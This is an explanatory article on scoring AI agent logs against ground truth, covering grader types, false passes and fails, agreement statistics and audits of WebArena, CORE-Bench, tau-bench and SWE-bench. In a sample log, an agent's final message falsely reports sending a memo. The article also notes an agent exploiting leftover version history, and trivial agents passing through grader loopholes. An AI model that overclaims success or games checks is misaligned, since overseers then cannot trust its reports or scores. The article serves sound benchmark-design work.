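# Scoring agent execution logs against ground truth: accuracy rates, partial credit and the errors of automated graders

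## From an execution log to a score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions with tools, usually over many steps. It might open a mailbox, read a file, run a program and look at a screenshot before deciding what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it the tools, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and ends the run (one attempt by an agent at one task). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

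Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a method for scoring them. They usually publish a single accuracy rate, the percentage of tasks or runs counted as successes. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, judges each run by comparing it with a reference, whatever the benchmark treats as ground truth for that task. Graders make mistakes, and readers can't detect them from the accuracy rate alone.

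### What a log holds

The execution log is the stored record of a run. *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, from Harbor, a framework for running agents in isolated environments, records a run as numbered steps. Each step has a source (the user, the agent or the system), and an agent's step can hold its message, its reasoning, each tool call with its exact arguments, the result, and the cost. Inspect's *Log Files*, the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a larger file that covers a whole evaluation. The file has a status field, which a reader should check before trusting the rest, followed by the configuration, any errors, and the input, output, reference and score for every task. Inspect keeps full copies of images by default. Users can turn this off to save space, but a grader working later from the log alone won't be able to see those images.

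Take an invented office task. The agent gets a mailbox with 14 sales emails from the third quarter. It must enter every confirmed order in a spreadsheet, state the total for the quarter, and email the sales director a one-page memo with a chart of sales by month. Twelve of the emails confirm one order each, one repeats an earlier confirmation, and one is a price enquiry that came to nothing. The correct total is $48,250. A log of one run, shortened, might look like this:

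| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_emails(folder="Sales", quarter=3)` | 14 emails |
| 2–15 | `read_email(id=1)`, and so on to `id=14` | text of each email |
| 16 | `write_cells(file="orders.xlsx", range="A2:D13")` | 12 rows written |
| 17 | `sum_cells(file="orders.xlsx", range="D2:D13")` | 48250 |
| 18 | `make_chart(by="month", file="chart.png")` | chart saved |
| 19 | `write_document(file="memo.docx", image="chart.png")` | memo saved |
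| 20 | `send_email(to="director", attach="memo.doc")` | error: file not found |
| 21 | none (final message: "Third-quarter sales were $48,250. I have sent the memo to the director.") | run ends |

This run's final message reports success, but step 20 shows that the memo was never sent because the agent mistyped the file name. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent can say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) treats false claims of success as a separate failure mode, "overclaim", and detects them by comparing the final message with the call log and the end state.

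A grader may need both the call log and the end state, since each can hold evidence that the other lacks. If an agent tries to write to an application without permission and the write fails, the end state is unchanged and only the call log shows the attempt. An error can also show only in the end state. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a benchmark of customer-management tasks, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe a run in which the agent put through a $15.50 checkout twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Storing the final files and databases alongside the log also makes it possible to regrade the run later with a corrected grader, without paying to run the agent again.

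### References and the graders that fit them

The sales task asks for several kinds of work, so it needs several kinds of reference.

| Part of the task | Possible reference | Grader that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly total | the number 48,250 | a program that extracts the number from the final message and compares it |
| Updated spreadsheet | the correct contents of each cell, including cells that should not have changed | a program that compares the final file with the reference file |
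| Conduct during the run | required actions (send the memo to the director) and forbidden ones (write to a customer) | a program that searches the tool calls in the log |
| Memo with chart | a model memo by a person, or a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria | a person, or a language model that can also read images |

Programs are fast and cheap and return the same verdict every time, but they tend to reject correct work that takes an unexpected form. A program that looks for "48,250" would fail an agent that wrote "$48.25 thousand". A language model used as a grader, or judge, handles free-form work better, but it costs more, can give a different verdict when it grades the same work again, and has to be checked against human graders first. Human experts are the standard against which the other two are measured, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises using programs where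 possible, judges where necessary, and people mainly for checking.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts graders by the kind of outcome in much the same way: text matching or a judge for answers, software tests for code, and state matching for changes to an environment. It adds that the reference for state matching should cover every state a successful run could reach. The sales task doesn't fix the order of the rows, so a grader using a reference file sorted by date would fail an agent that sorted by customer, unless the grader ignores row order.

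The benchmark also needs a rule for combining the parts into one score. Banerjee and colleagues count a run as a success only if it passes every check the task declares. Under that rule the run above fails, although its total and its spreadsheet are right. A benchmark that gives partial credit would score it between 0 and 1.

### From one run to a published percentage

The agent works on a task until the scaffold ends the run, and the benchmark's software saves the log and the output files. The grader compares these with the reference and returns a verdict, which is pass, fail or a score between 0 and 1. The software then averages the verdicts. For example, *LabOSBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated scientific instruments, logs the number of runs, the number of successes and the success rate for every subtask. The official score comes from the successes. Other entries, such as the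 number of steps the agent took, help explain failures.

Automation is hard to avoid at the scale of current evaluations, which produce more text than people will read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, with logs that hold 2.5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of model calls.

The simplicity of the chain is a little deceptive. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, identifies four places where an error can enter without any warning:

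- The grader may start only when a run ends in a particular way. On one airline customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose scaffold often closed its conversations differently, so the grader never ran on about half of its runs and the leaderboard stored them as failures.
- Several layers of software may log the same model call, and a program that adds up the layers then counts its cost twice.
- To work out the correct end state, some graders replay the reference actions in the environment the agent used. Those actions can end up in the log as if the agent had taken them.
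- Benchmarks revise their graders while old scores stay on the leaderboard, so two numbers in one column may come from different graders.

When someone corrects a score in Inspect, the software keeps the original value and can record who made the change and why.

### Why this is harder than marking a multiple-choice test

Grading an agent takes more than comparing its answer with a key, because correct results can differ and how the agent reached them matters. In a multiple-choice test, every correct answer is the same letter, and the grader checks only that letter, regardless of how the model chose it.

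An agent can usually reach the goal by many routes. In the sales task, it could read the emails in any order, search for the word "confirmed", or write a short program to extract the amounts. A grader that requires one sequence of tool calls will fail good runs. Anthropic found such checks too brittle for this reason and prefers to grade what the agent produced. Grading the output can also fail a good run if the benchmark's designers did not foresee the solution. On a flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but it failed the test as written. The path still matters when the task forbids certain actions, such as emailing the wrong customer, even if the final spreadsheet is correct.

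The environment can also change between runs. If a fifteenth order arrives in a live mailbox after the first run, the reference total is wrong for the second. Data left over from earlier runs can distort scores too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing all old data before each task and freezing the environment when the benchmark is released.

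The output's form can also be wrong. A spreadsheet can show the right total but store it as text, which breaks later calculations. A chart can plot the right numbers with labels too small to read. To catch such faults, a grader has to open the file and sometimes check how it looks, and each extra step adds software that may fail.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the run completed the task. They cite τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, as an example of a failure of task validity. Some of its requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies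 also leaves the database unchanged, and it was graded as successful on 38% of the airline tasks.

### False passes and false fails

Outcome validity can fail in two ways. The grader can pass a run that did not do the task (a false pass) or fail a run that did (a false fail). The run in the log above would be a false pass if the grader checked only the total. A program that rejects "$48.25 thousand" produces a false fail.

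Suppose that experts check 100 runs of the sales task by hand and find that 40 of them did everything. Setting the grader's verdicts against theirs gives this table:

| | Did the task | Did not do the task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 36 | 9 (false passes) | 45 |
| Grader fails | 4 (false fails) | 51 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The usual measures of a grader all come from these four counts.

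- Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are real successes: 36 out of 45, or 80%.
- Recall, which medical statistics calls sensitivity, is the share of real successes that the grader passes: 36 out of 40, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of real failures that the grader fails: 51 out of 60, or 85%.

The published accuracy rate would be 45%, when the true rate is 40%. Thirteen verdicts are wrong, but the rate is off by only five points because the errors partly cancel. A nearly correct accuracy rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct, which matters to anyone studying the failures or training a model on the successes.

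Precision also depends on how hard the tasks are. If this grader had the same recall and specificity on a benchmark where only 5 runs in 100 really succeed, it would pass 4 or 5 of those, along with about 14 of the 95 failures. Its precision would drop to roughly 24%, and the published success rate would be about 19%, nearly four times the true rate of 5%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Precision and recall require verdicts that can be treated as the truth. Often there is only a second opinion, from another judge or another person, and we can measure only how far the two agree. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives the standard terms, which are validity for comparison with a gold standard and reliability for comparison with another rater. Perfect reliability does not guarantee validity, because both graders can make the same mistake.

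Raw agreement is the share of runs on which both give the same verdict. In the table above it is 36 + 51 out of 100, or 87%. Some of that would occur even if the two sides handed out their verdicts at random. The grader passes 45% of runs and the experts pass 40%, so by luck alone both would pass 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of runs and both would fail 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%. That makes 51% expected agreement. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the two actually cover:

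kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Scott's pi uses the same formula but assumes that both graders pass runs at the same underlying rate, which here is their average of 42.5%. Expected agreement is then 0.425² + 0.575², or about 0.51, and pi also comes to 0.73. Pi and kappa differ more when one grader is much more lenient than the other.

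The correction matters most on hard benchmarks, where nearly every run fails. Each row below describes 100 runs, with a grader and an expert agreeing on 90 of them. The bottom two rows use counts from Shankar and Bangdiwala, with passes and failures swapped.

| Both pass | Only the grader passes | Only the expert passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
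| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the bottom row, the grader passed five runs that the expert failed and missed all five successes, so its precision and recall are both zero. A grader that failed every run without reading the logs would have higher raw agreement, at 95%, and a kappa of exactly 0.

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is too low in such cases. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues conclude that kappa misleads when one category dominates, and recommend another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which gave 0.88. Their argument has some merit, because raters who put most cases in one category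 may simply be right, and kappa doesn't reflect that.

For graders of agents, though, AC1 seems the riskier choice. It is high in the bottom row of the table, at 0.89, even though the grader found none of the successes. On a hard benchmark, successes are few, and the score is supposed to count them. If a developer publishes the four counts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, as well as precision and recall if the expert's verdicts can be treated as the truth.

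## Matching a final answer against a reference

The simplest reference is a stored answer, such as the 48,250 in the sales task. Graders differ in how closely the agent's answer has to match it. The strictest fail a run over a stray currency sign, while the loosest use a language model to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. Strict comparisons tend to produce false fails and loose ones false passes, but any comparison can produce both.

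### From identical strings to a model's opinion

The examples below all use the sales task, with "48,250" as the stored reference.

| Comparison | What counts as a match | A wrong answer it can accept | A right answer it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | identical strings | a total that counts the repeated order twice, if whoever wrote the reference made the same slip | $48,250 |
| Match after normalising | identical strings once the grader has removed currency signs, commas and outer punctuation | (48,250), which in accounts means a loss | forty-eight thousand two hundred and fifty |
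| Substring match | the reference appears somewhere in the answer | $148,250 | 48250 |
| Numeric tolerance of 1% | a number within 482.50 of the reference | 47,900, from an agent that missed a $350 order | 48.25, labelled "thousands of dollars" |
| Equivalence check by a model | the model judges that the answers agree | three monthly figures that add up to 47,250 | $48.250,00 in continental notation, which the model reads as 48 dollars |

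Exact match can pass a wrong answer only if the reference is wrong, though an agent can also reach the right string by luck or a shortcut. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on working copies of shopping, forum and other websites, uses exact match for some of its questions. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, corrected one of WebArena's reference counts from 24 orders to 21, and the misspelling "canlled" in another task.

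Normalising removes differences that don't affect the meaning. The grader in *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, ignores case, accents, extra spaces, Markdown, and leading and trailing punctuation, and has separate functions for numbers and for ordered and unordered lists. A grader should ignore order for "which customers placed orders?" but not for "rank the customers by spending". Units and dates need their own conversion rules. "90 minutes" should match "1.5 hours", and 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London but 4 March in New York, so a grader that assumes one convention will misread dates written in the other. These rules can't match an abbreviation to a full name, so the benchmark has to store the alternative as a second acceptable answer.

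Substring matching lets the agent answer in a sentence. WebArena relies on it heavily, using it for 176 tasks and exact match for 45, by *Surfer 2*'s count. But if the reference is "48,250", substring matching also accepts "the total is not 48,250", and it passes an agent that lists every candidate. Zhu and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, where some stored answers are as short as "4", with an agent that output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returned empty replies scored only 2 and 3.6 points lower, respectively, so most of those passes weren't due to substring matching. *TimeWarp*'s grader matches only whole words, so "10" doesn't match inside "100", and it can also fail an answer that contains a forbidden string.

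A percentage tolerance suits measurements but not every number. If the correct answer is the year 2026, a 1% tolerance would accept an answer that is 20 years off. A count of customers should usually match exactly.

In an equivalence check, a language model is given the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and judges only whether the two answers agree. A typical prompt, from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), states that the reference is always correct, that only the final answer counts, and that the wording can differ if the meaning is the same. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the model doesn't have to solve the problem. But a model that treats the reference as always correct will fail an agent that correctly found 21 orders when the reference has 24. *LivingArena* (2026) adds an earlier check, in which a model rejects the question if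 the question itself, the reference or the method of verification seems doubtful. That helps only where the model can recognise the error. A later section covers how far to trust models as judges more generally.

### The WebArena fault and its repairs

One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and WebArena marked the answer correct.

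The language model in WebArena's grader made this mistake. Neither exact match nor a substring search for "63" could have accepted the answer. The mistake is usually cited alongside a figure of 5.2 percentage points for how much WebArena overstates agents' performance. Zhu and colleagues' introduction attributes that overstatement to string matching, but their detailed findings give a range of 1.4 to 5.2 points and attribute it to string matching and the model together. Their blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, also attributes it to both, with a range of 1.6 to 5.2. The 5.2 points are best read as the upper end for WebArena's answer grading as a whole. Impossible tasks, for which the reference is "N/A", contributed to the overstatement because the model accepted an empty reply as a match.

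WebArena's graders also mark some successful runs as failures. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset in four configurations and had people review every run that the grader marked as a failure. The reviewers checked the state of the website, the screenshots and the final answer, and changed a verdict only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They found 9 to 14 more successes per configuration, which raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best configuration, the rate rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. Common causes of the grader's errors were strict formatting requirements, changes to the website that it missed, and agents ending the run in a way that was incompatible with it.

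Because the reviewers looked only at failures, their corrections could only raise the score. Zhu and colleagues looked for false passes and used different agents, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show that WebArena is slightly too harsh. Its graders err by several points in each direction, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

Later versions have repaired the answer grading in nearly opposite ways. ServiceNow, a software company, removed the language model. *WebArena Verified* reports that the company audited all 812 tasks and replaced substring matching with a comparison that takes account of the data type, which cut false fails by about 11% on the baseline agent it tested. Agents now return their answers in JSON, a structured text format with named fields. Task 107, for instance, asks for the number of successful orders in each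 month, and its new wording, shown in ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, requests a list of objects with a "month" and a "count" field. For tasks that can't be done, specific codes such as "not found" and "permission denied" replace the catch-all "N/A", according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, so an empty reply should no longer pass.

Some questions had to change before a program could match their answers against a reference. One used to ask for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences, and now asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer reliably, which makes the score more accurate, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can work out what the reviewers disliked.

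*Surfer 2* replaced string matching with five GPT-4.1 judges that vote. It argues that this is stricter than substring matching and more forgiving than exact match. Voting reduces random variation, but five copies of one model may all make the same error in arithmetic. Its developers also had a conflict of interest because they chose the grader for their own agent. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark on the WebArena sites, kept exact matching for many answers but changed the instructions to tell agents to give only the answer. A reader comparing "WebArena" scores from different papers should check which grader produced them.

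### CORE-Bench and its prediction intervals

Some correct answers vary from run to run. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. On its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a README file but no working setup, so it must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy. A task counts as a success only if every answer is right. The best agent at launch solved 21% of the 45 test tasks at this level.

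When a paper's code trains a model from a random starting point, the model's accuracy differs slightly from run to run. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any numeric answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time.

The derivation is short. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new result has variance σ², and the mean of n earlier results has variance σ²/n, so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The true σ is unknown, and the grader estimates it by s, the standard deviation of the n results. To allow for the error in that estimate, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs it is 4.30, instead of the familiar 1.96, and the interval is

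mean ± 4.30 × s × √(4/3)

If three runs give 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation s is √((0.02² + 0² + 0.02²) / 2) = 0.02. The margin is 4.30 × 0.02 × 1.155 = 0.099, so the grader accepts anything from about 0.73 to 0.93.

This interval is very wide, about five times the distance between the lowest and the highest run. If the paper also reports a weaker model at 0.76 accuracy, an agent that reads that model's row by mistake will pass. The width comes mostly from having only three runs. Ten runs with the same s would give an interval of 0.78 to 0.88. Even a perfectly calibrated interval rejects about one correct result in 20, and the risk grows when a task has several such questions.

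Intervals that are too narrow turned out to be a bigger problem in practice than ones that are too wide. If all three runs give 0.83, then s and the margin are both zero, and the interval contains only 0.83. A grader using that interval rejects 0.8300000000000001, which the same calculation can produce with a different version of a library because computers store most decimals as approximations. It also rejects 0.8312, although the paper's own chart may have rounded that number to 0.83. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary at random, but the grader also applied this formula, which was designed for noisy results, to every numeric question among the other 164.

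### How the CORE-Bench errors came to light

These faults attracted little attention while agents actually failed most tasks. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, its coding scaffold, and reported a much higher score and several grading errors. The benchmark's team checked his results and in December published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which reports errors in nine tasks. In eight of them, zero-width intervals or ambiguous questions could cause valid answers to be marked wrong, and the team manually graded Opus 4.5's answers as correct. They removed the ninth because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works.

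The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the percentages, from which the number of tasks follows.

| Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent (the benchmark's standard scaffold), automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, after manual grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The score rose by 53 points. The change of scaffold accounts for about 36 of them and the corrections for about 18. The corrections added only seven passes, so one of the eight answers had apparently passed already. Of the ten runs that the automatic grader failed, only two were real failures by the agent. As agents improve, a grader's false fails make up a growing share of all failures, and they can be the majority when scores are near the top of a benchmark.

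The split between scaffold and grading is uncertain, because the leaderboard shows a manually validated score only for the Claude Code run with Opus 4.5. Some of CORE-Agent's 26 failures may also have been grading errors, in which case the scaffold made a difference of less than 36 points. The 95.5% at the top of the table and the 62.2% below it, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore come from different grading procedures.

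The manual check had a blind spot as well, since it was a search for false fails. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later examined passes as well as failures, using language models to flag suspicious logs and people to read them. They found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer from a file that was already there, without reproducing anything. They also raised the number of tasks with outright errors to 15:

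- seven had grading errors, such as rejecting unrounded numbers
- four were unsolvable, for example because data had disappeared
- three had unclear or mistaken questions
- one had a wrong reference: the question asked for the highest value on an axis and the stored answer was the lowest.

Their corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. It drops 16 of the original 45, edits others and adds ten. The grading script still uses the prediction interval but extends each end by the default tolerance of a standard Python function. For a value near 0.83, that tolerance is less than 0.00001, which is enough to cover floating-point differences but not rounding. A separate change makes the script accept an unrounded result where the reference is rounded. The script also treats the logical value True and the word "True" as the same answer, and allows several answers to some questions.

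Agents still score near the ceiling on v1.1, with the best at 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code scored 89.7% and CORE-Agent 82.1%, a gap of under 8 points, compared with 36 on the old benchmark. The tasks, time limits and reasoning settings all changed between the two comparisons, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to better grading alone. The smaller gap is still a reason to doubt that two thirds of the original rise came from the scaffold.

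### Choices for someone building a grader

Benchmark builders should state the required answer format in the task. Zhu and colleagues treat violating a stated format as a real failure, but violating an unstated one as a fault in the benchmark. They cite earlier work in which hidden assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%. A separate field for the answer avoids most extraction problems, but it also tests whether the agent can fill in a form, which can noticeably affect weaker models' scores. Siegel and colleagues found that a general-purpose agent often left out the report file or used the wrong field names. Adding a check for this, together with some hints, raised GPT-4o's score on the easiest level from 36% to 60%. Recording "no readable answer" separately from "wrong answer" would help readers see how much of the failure rate is due to format.

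The tolerance should depend on why correct answers differ. Counts need none, deterministic calculations need a tiny allowance for floating-point error, and rounded references need an allowance for rounding. Since December 2025, Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, has rounded the agent's answer to the precision of the reference. This correctly accepts 0.8312 when the reference is 0.83, but it would also accept 0.6 when the reference is a bare "1". Random results need an interval, preferably from more than three runs. In a separate study of people reproducing papers, Nadgir and colleagues sensibly rounded and compared first, and computed a prediction interval from repeated runs only if that failed.

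Three runs may not show that an answer is random. The answer to one CORE-Bench question was the label of a line on a chart, and three runs of the code agreed on it. After several agents had failed with no visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a result comes out one way 80% of the time and another way 20% of the time, three runs will all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³).

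It is hard to list every acceptable answer in advance. One CORE-Bench question asked for a p-value (a measure of statistical significance), but three in the output fitted the description, and v1.1 accepts all of them. Another question involved a number that appeared unrounded in a chart's title and rounded in its legend. The best place to look for missing alternatives is among the failures of strong agents, particularly where several give the same "wrong" answer. Rewording the question is often better than accepting more answers, since each added answer makes a lucky guess or a misreading more likely to pass.

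**Some correct answers change with time.** The most reliable solution is to freeze the environment, including the software versions. One CORE-Bench answer, for example, differs between Python 3.6, which the original paper used, and Python 3.12 with newer libraries. If a task has to use live data, the question can name a date, or the grader can recompute the reference at the time of the run. Otherwise someone has to keep checking the references. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites, and excluded questions whose source pages were inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the stored answer. That left 420 questions, so accuracy rates on them aren't directly comparable with earlier rates on the full set.

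## Checking the end state and the recorded actions

In many tasks, an agent has to change something, such as a booking, a spreadsheet or a program. Comparing its reply with a stored answer can't show whether it made the change. The grader can instead compare the environment's final state with a reference state. It can also check the logged tool calls against lists of required and forbidden calls.

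### Comparing databases in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made state comparison a common way to grade customer-service agents. In one retail task, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, Mei wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The task file therefore stores one reference action, a call to `return_delivered_order_items` for the water bottle, and two strings that the agent's messages to her must include, "54.04" and "41.64".

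The grading works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a fresh copy of the shop's database. It talks to the simulated customer and calls tools until the customer ends the conversation.
2. The grader takes another fresh copy and runs the reference actions on it. The tools are deterministic, so this always produces the same reference state.
3. The grader compares the two databases in full. *τ-bench*'s successors often do this with a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if any record differs. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), for example, uses the SHA-256 hash.
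4. The grader searches the agent's messages for the required strings.
5. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the grader multiplies them, so the run passes only if both succeed.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) runs this comparison only after the conversation ends. Separating the replay from the run also helps keep the grader's own actions out of the stored log.

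Looking up a record doesn't change the database, so the agent can look things up in any order. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that many routes can be correct as long as they lead to the target state. Comparing the full database also catches unwanted changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) examined 79,853 failed runs of business tasks and found an unintended change or side effect in 43% of them. In 81% of the failures, the agent had changed something and then ended the conversation normally, so a grader that checked only for those two things would have passed these runs.

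The method requires each task to have exactly one correct end state. Yao and colleagues wrote customer instructions that settled every choice, such as which card to use. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved for ambiguities.

A reference can still be wrong. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, separates its checks into the end state, the information the agent gave, statements in plain language, and required actions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench run in which the customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The database matched and the agent had taken all five expected actions, but the run failed because the reply didn't contain "1628", a reference total that mistakenly included the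 cancelled flights.

### An agent that did nothing

State comparison is weak when the correct response is to refuse. Some τ-bench requests, for example, ask for changes to a ticket that can't be changed. The list of reference actions is then empty, so replaying it alters nothing. Unless the task also has required strings, an agent that does nothing passes both checks.

Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail set. Zhu and colleagues' empty agent got its airline score from these tasks without ever calling a tool. GPT-4o, the best model in Yao and colleagues' original tests, scored lower than the empty agent on the airline set, at about 35%.

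An unchanged database is the right end state for these tasks, but it isn't evidence that the agent understood the policy. An agent that explains the rule, one that misunderstands the request and one that crashes at the first step all pass. The grader could require the agent to tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed, or require the log to show that it looked up the ticket. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends using reference states too complex to reach with a trivial change, and checking records that should stay the same as well as those that should change.

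Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find this fault before release. Subtracting its 38% from another agent's score would be wrong, because a good agent may have refused those requests for the right reason. The other agent's score on the 31 airline tasks that the do-nothing agent fails would be more informative.

### Scripts that inspect files and applications

OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, has a separate checking script for each task because a desktop computer has no single database to compare. After the run, the script fetches a file or setting from the machine, extracts the relevant part and compares it with the expected value. It might read certain cells in a saved spreadsheet or, for a browser task, look for an element in a web page's HTML.

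Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that screenshots often can't replace such scripts, because a changed file or a background process may not appear on the screen. But they argue that handwritten scripts grade inaccurately when a task has several valid solutions. This problem affects OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark, and AndroidWorld, a similar benchmark for phones.

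If the sales task also asked for the tax on each order without naming a column, a script that reads only column E would fail an agent that put the correct amounts in column F under a clear heading. A script can also wrongly fail an agent because of the method it used. Cui and colleagues show an agent installing Spotify on Ubuntu through Snap, one of the system's ways of installing software. A script that searched only for programs installed another way would fail that run, even though Spotify was installed.

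Scripts also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, often because the scripts relied on the old HTML. They report that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks could cause.

As with answer formats, the simplest fix is often to state the requirement in the task, in this case the column. Where the route or location doesn't matter, the script should accept any, and its author should test it on correct solutions that other people produced in their own way.

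### Unit tests as the reference

For code, a fixed end state would be far too strict, since programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. SWE-bench therefore uses unit tests, which are short programs that check how other code behaves. Its tasks come from issues that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

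- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed
- regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The run succeeds only if every test passes. Developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, so a correct patch can fail. In one task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests have checked any behaviour. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers fixed three issues at once. The tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one of them.

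OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version that human experts had already screened for such faults. It chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required unstated implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the issue didn't mention. Because OpenAI selected only tasks that were difficult for o3, 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500.

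Such tests can also reward memory, because a model that saw the original fix in its training data may know the name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added a parameter called `edit_only` around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't explicitly ask for it.

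OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

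| Fault in SWE-bench Pro | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details that the task doesn't specify | false fail |
| The task omits requirements that the tests check | false fail |
| The task points the agent towards the wrong behaviour | false fail |
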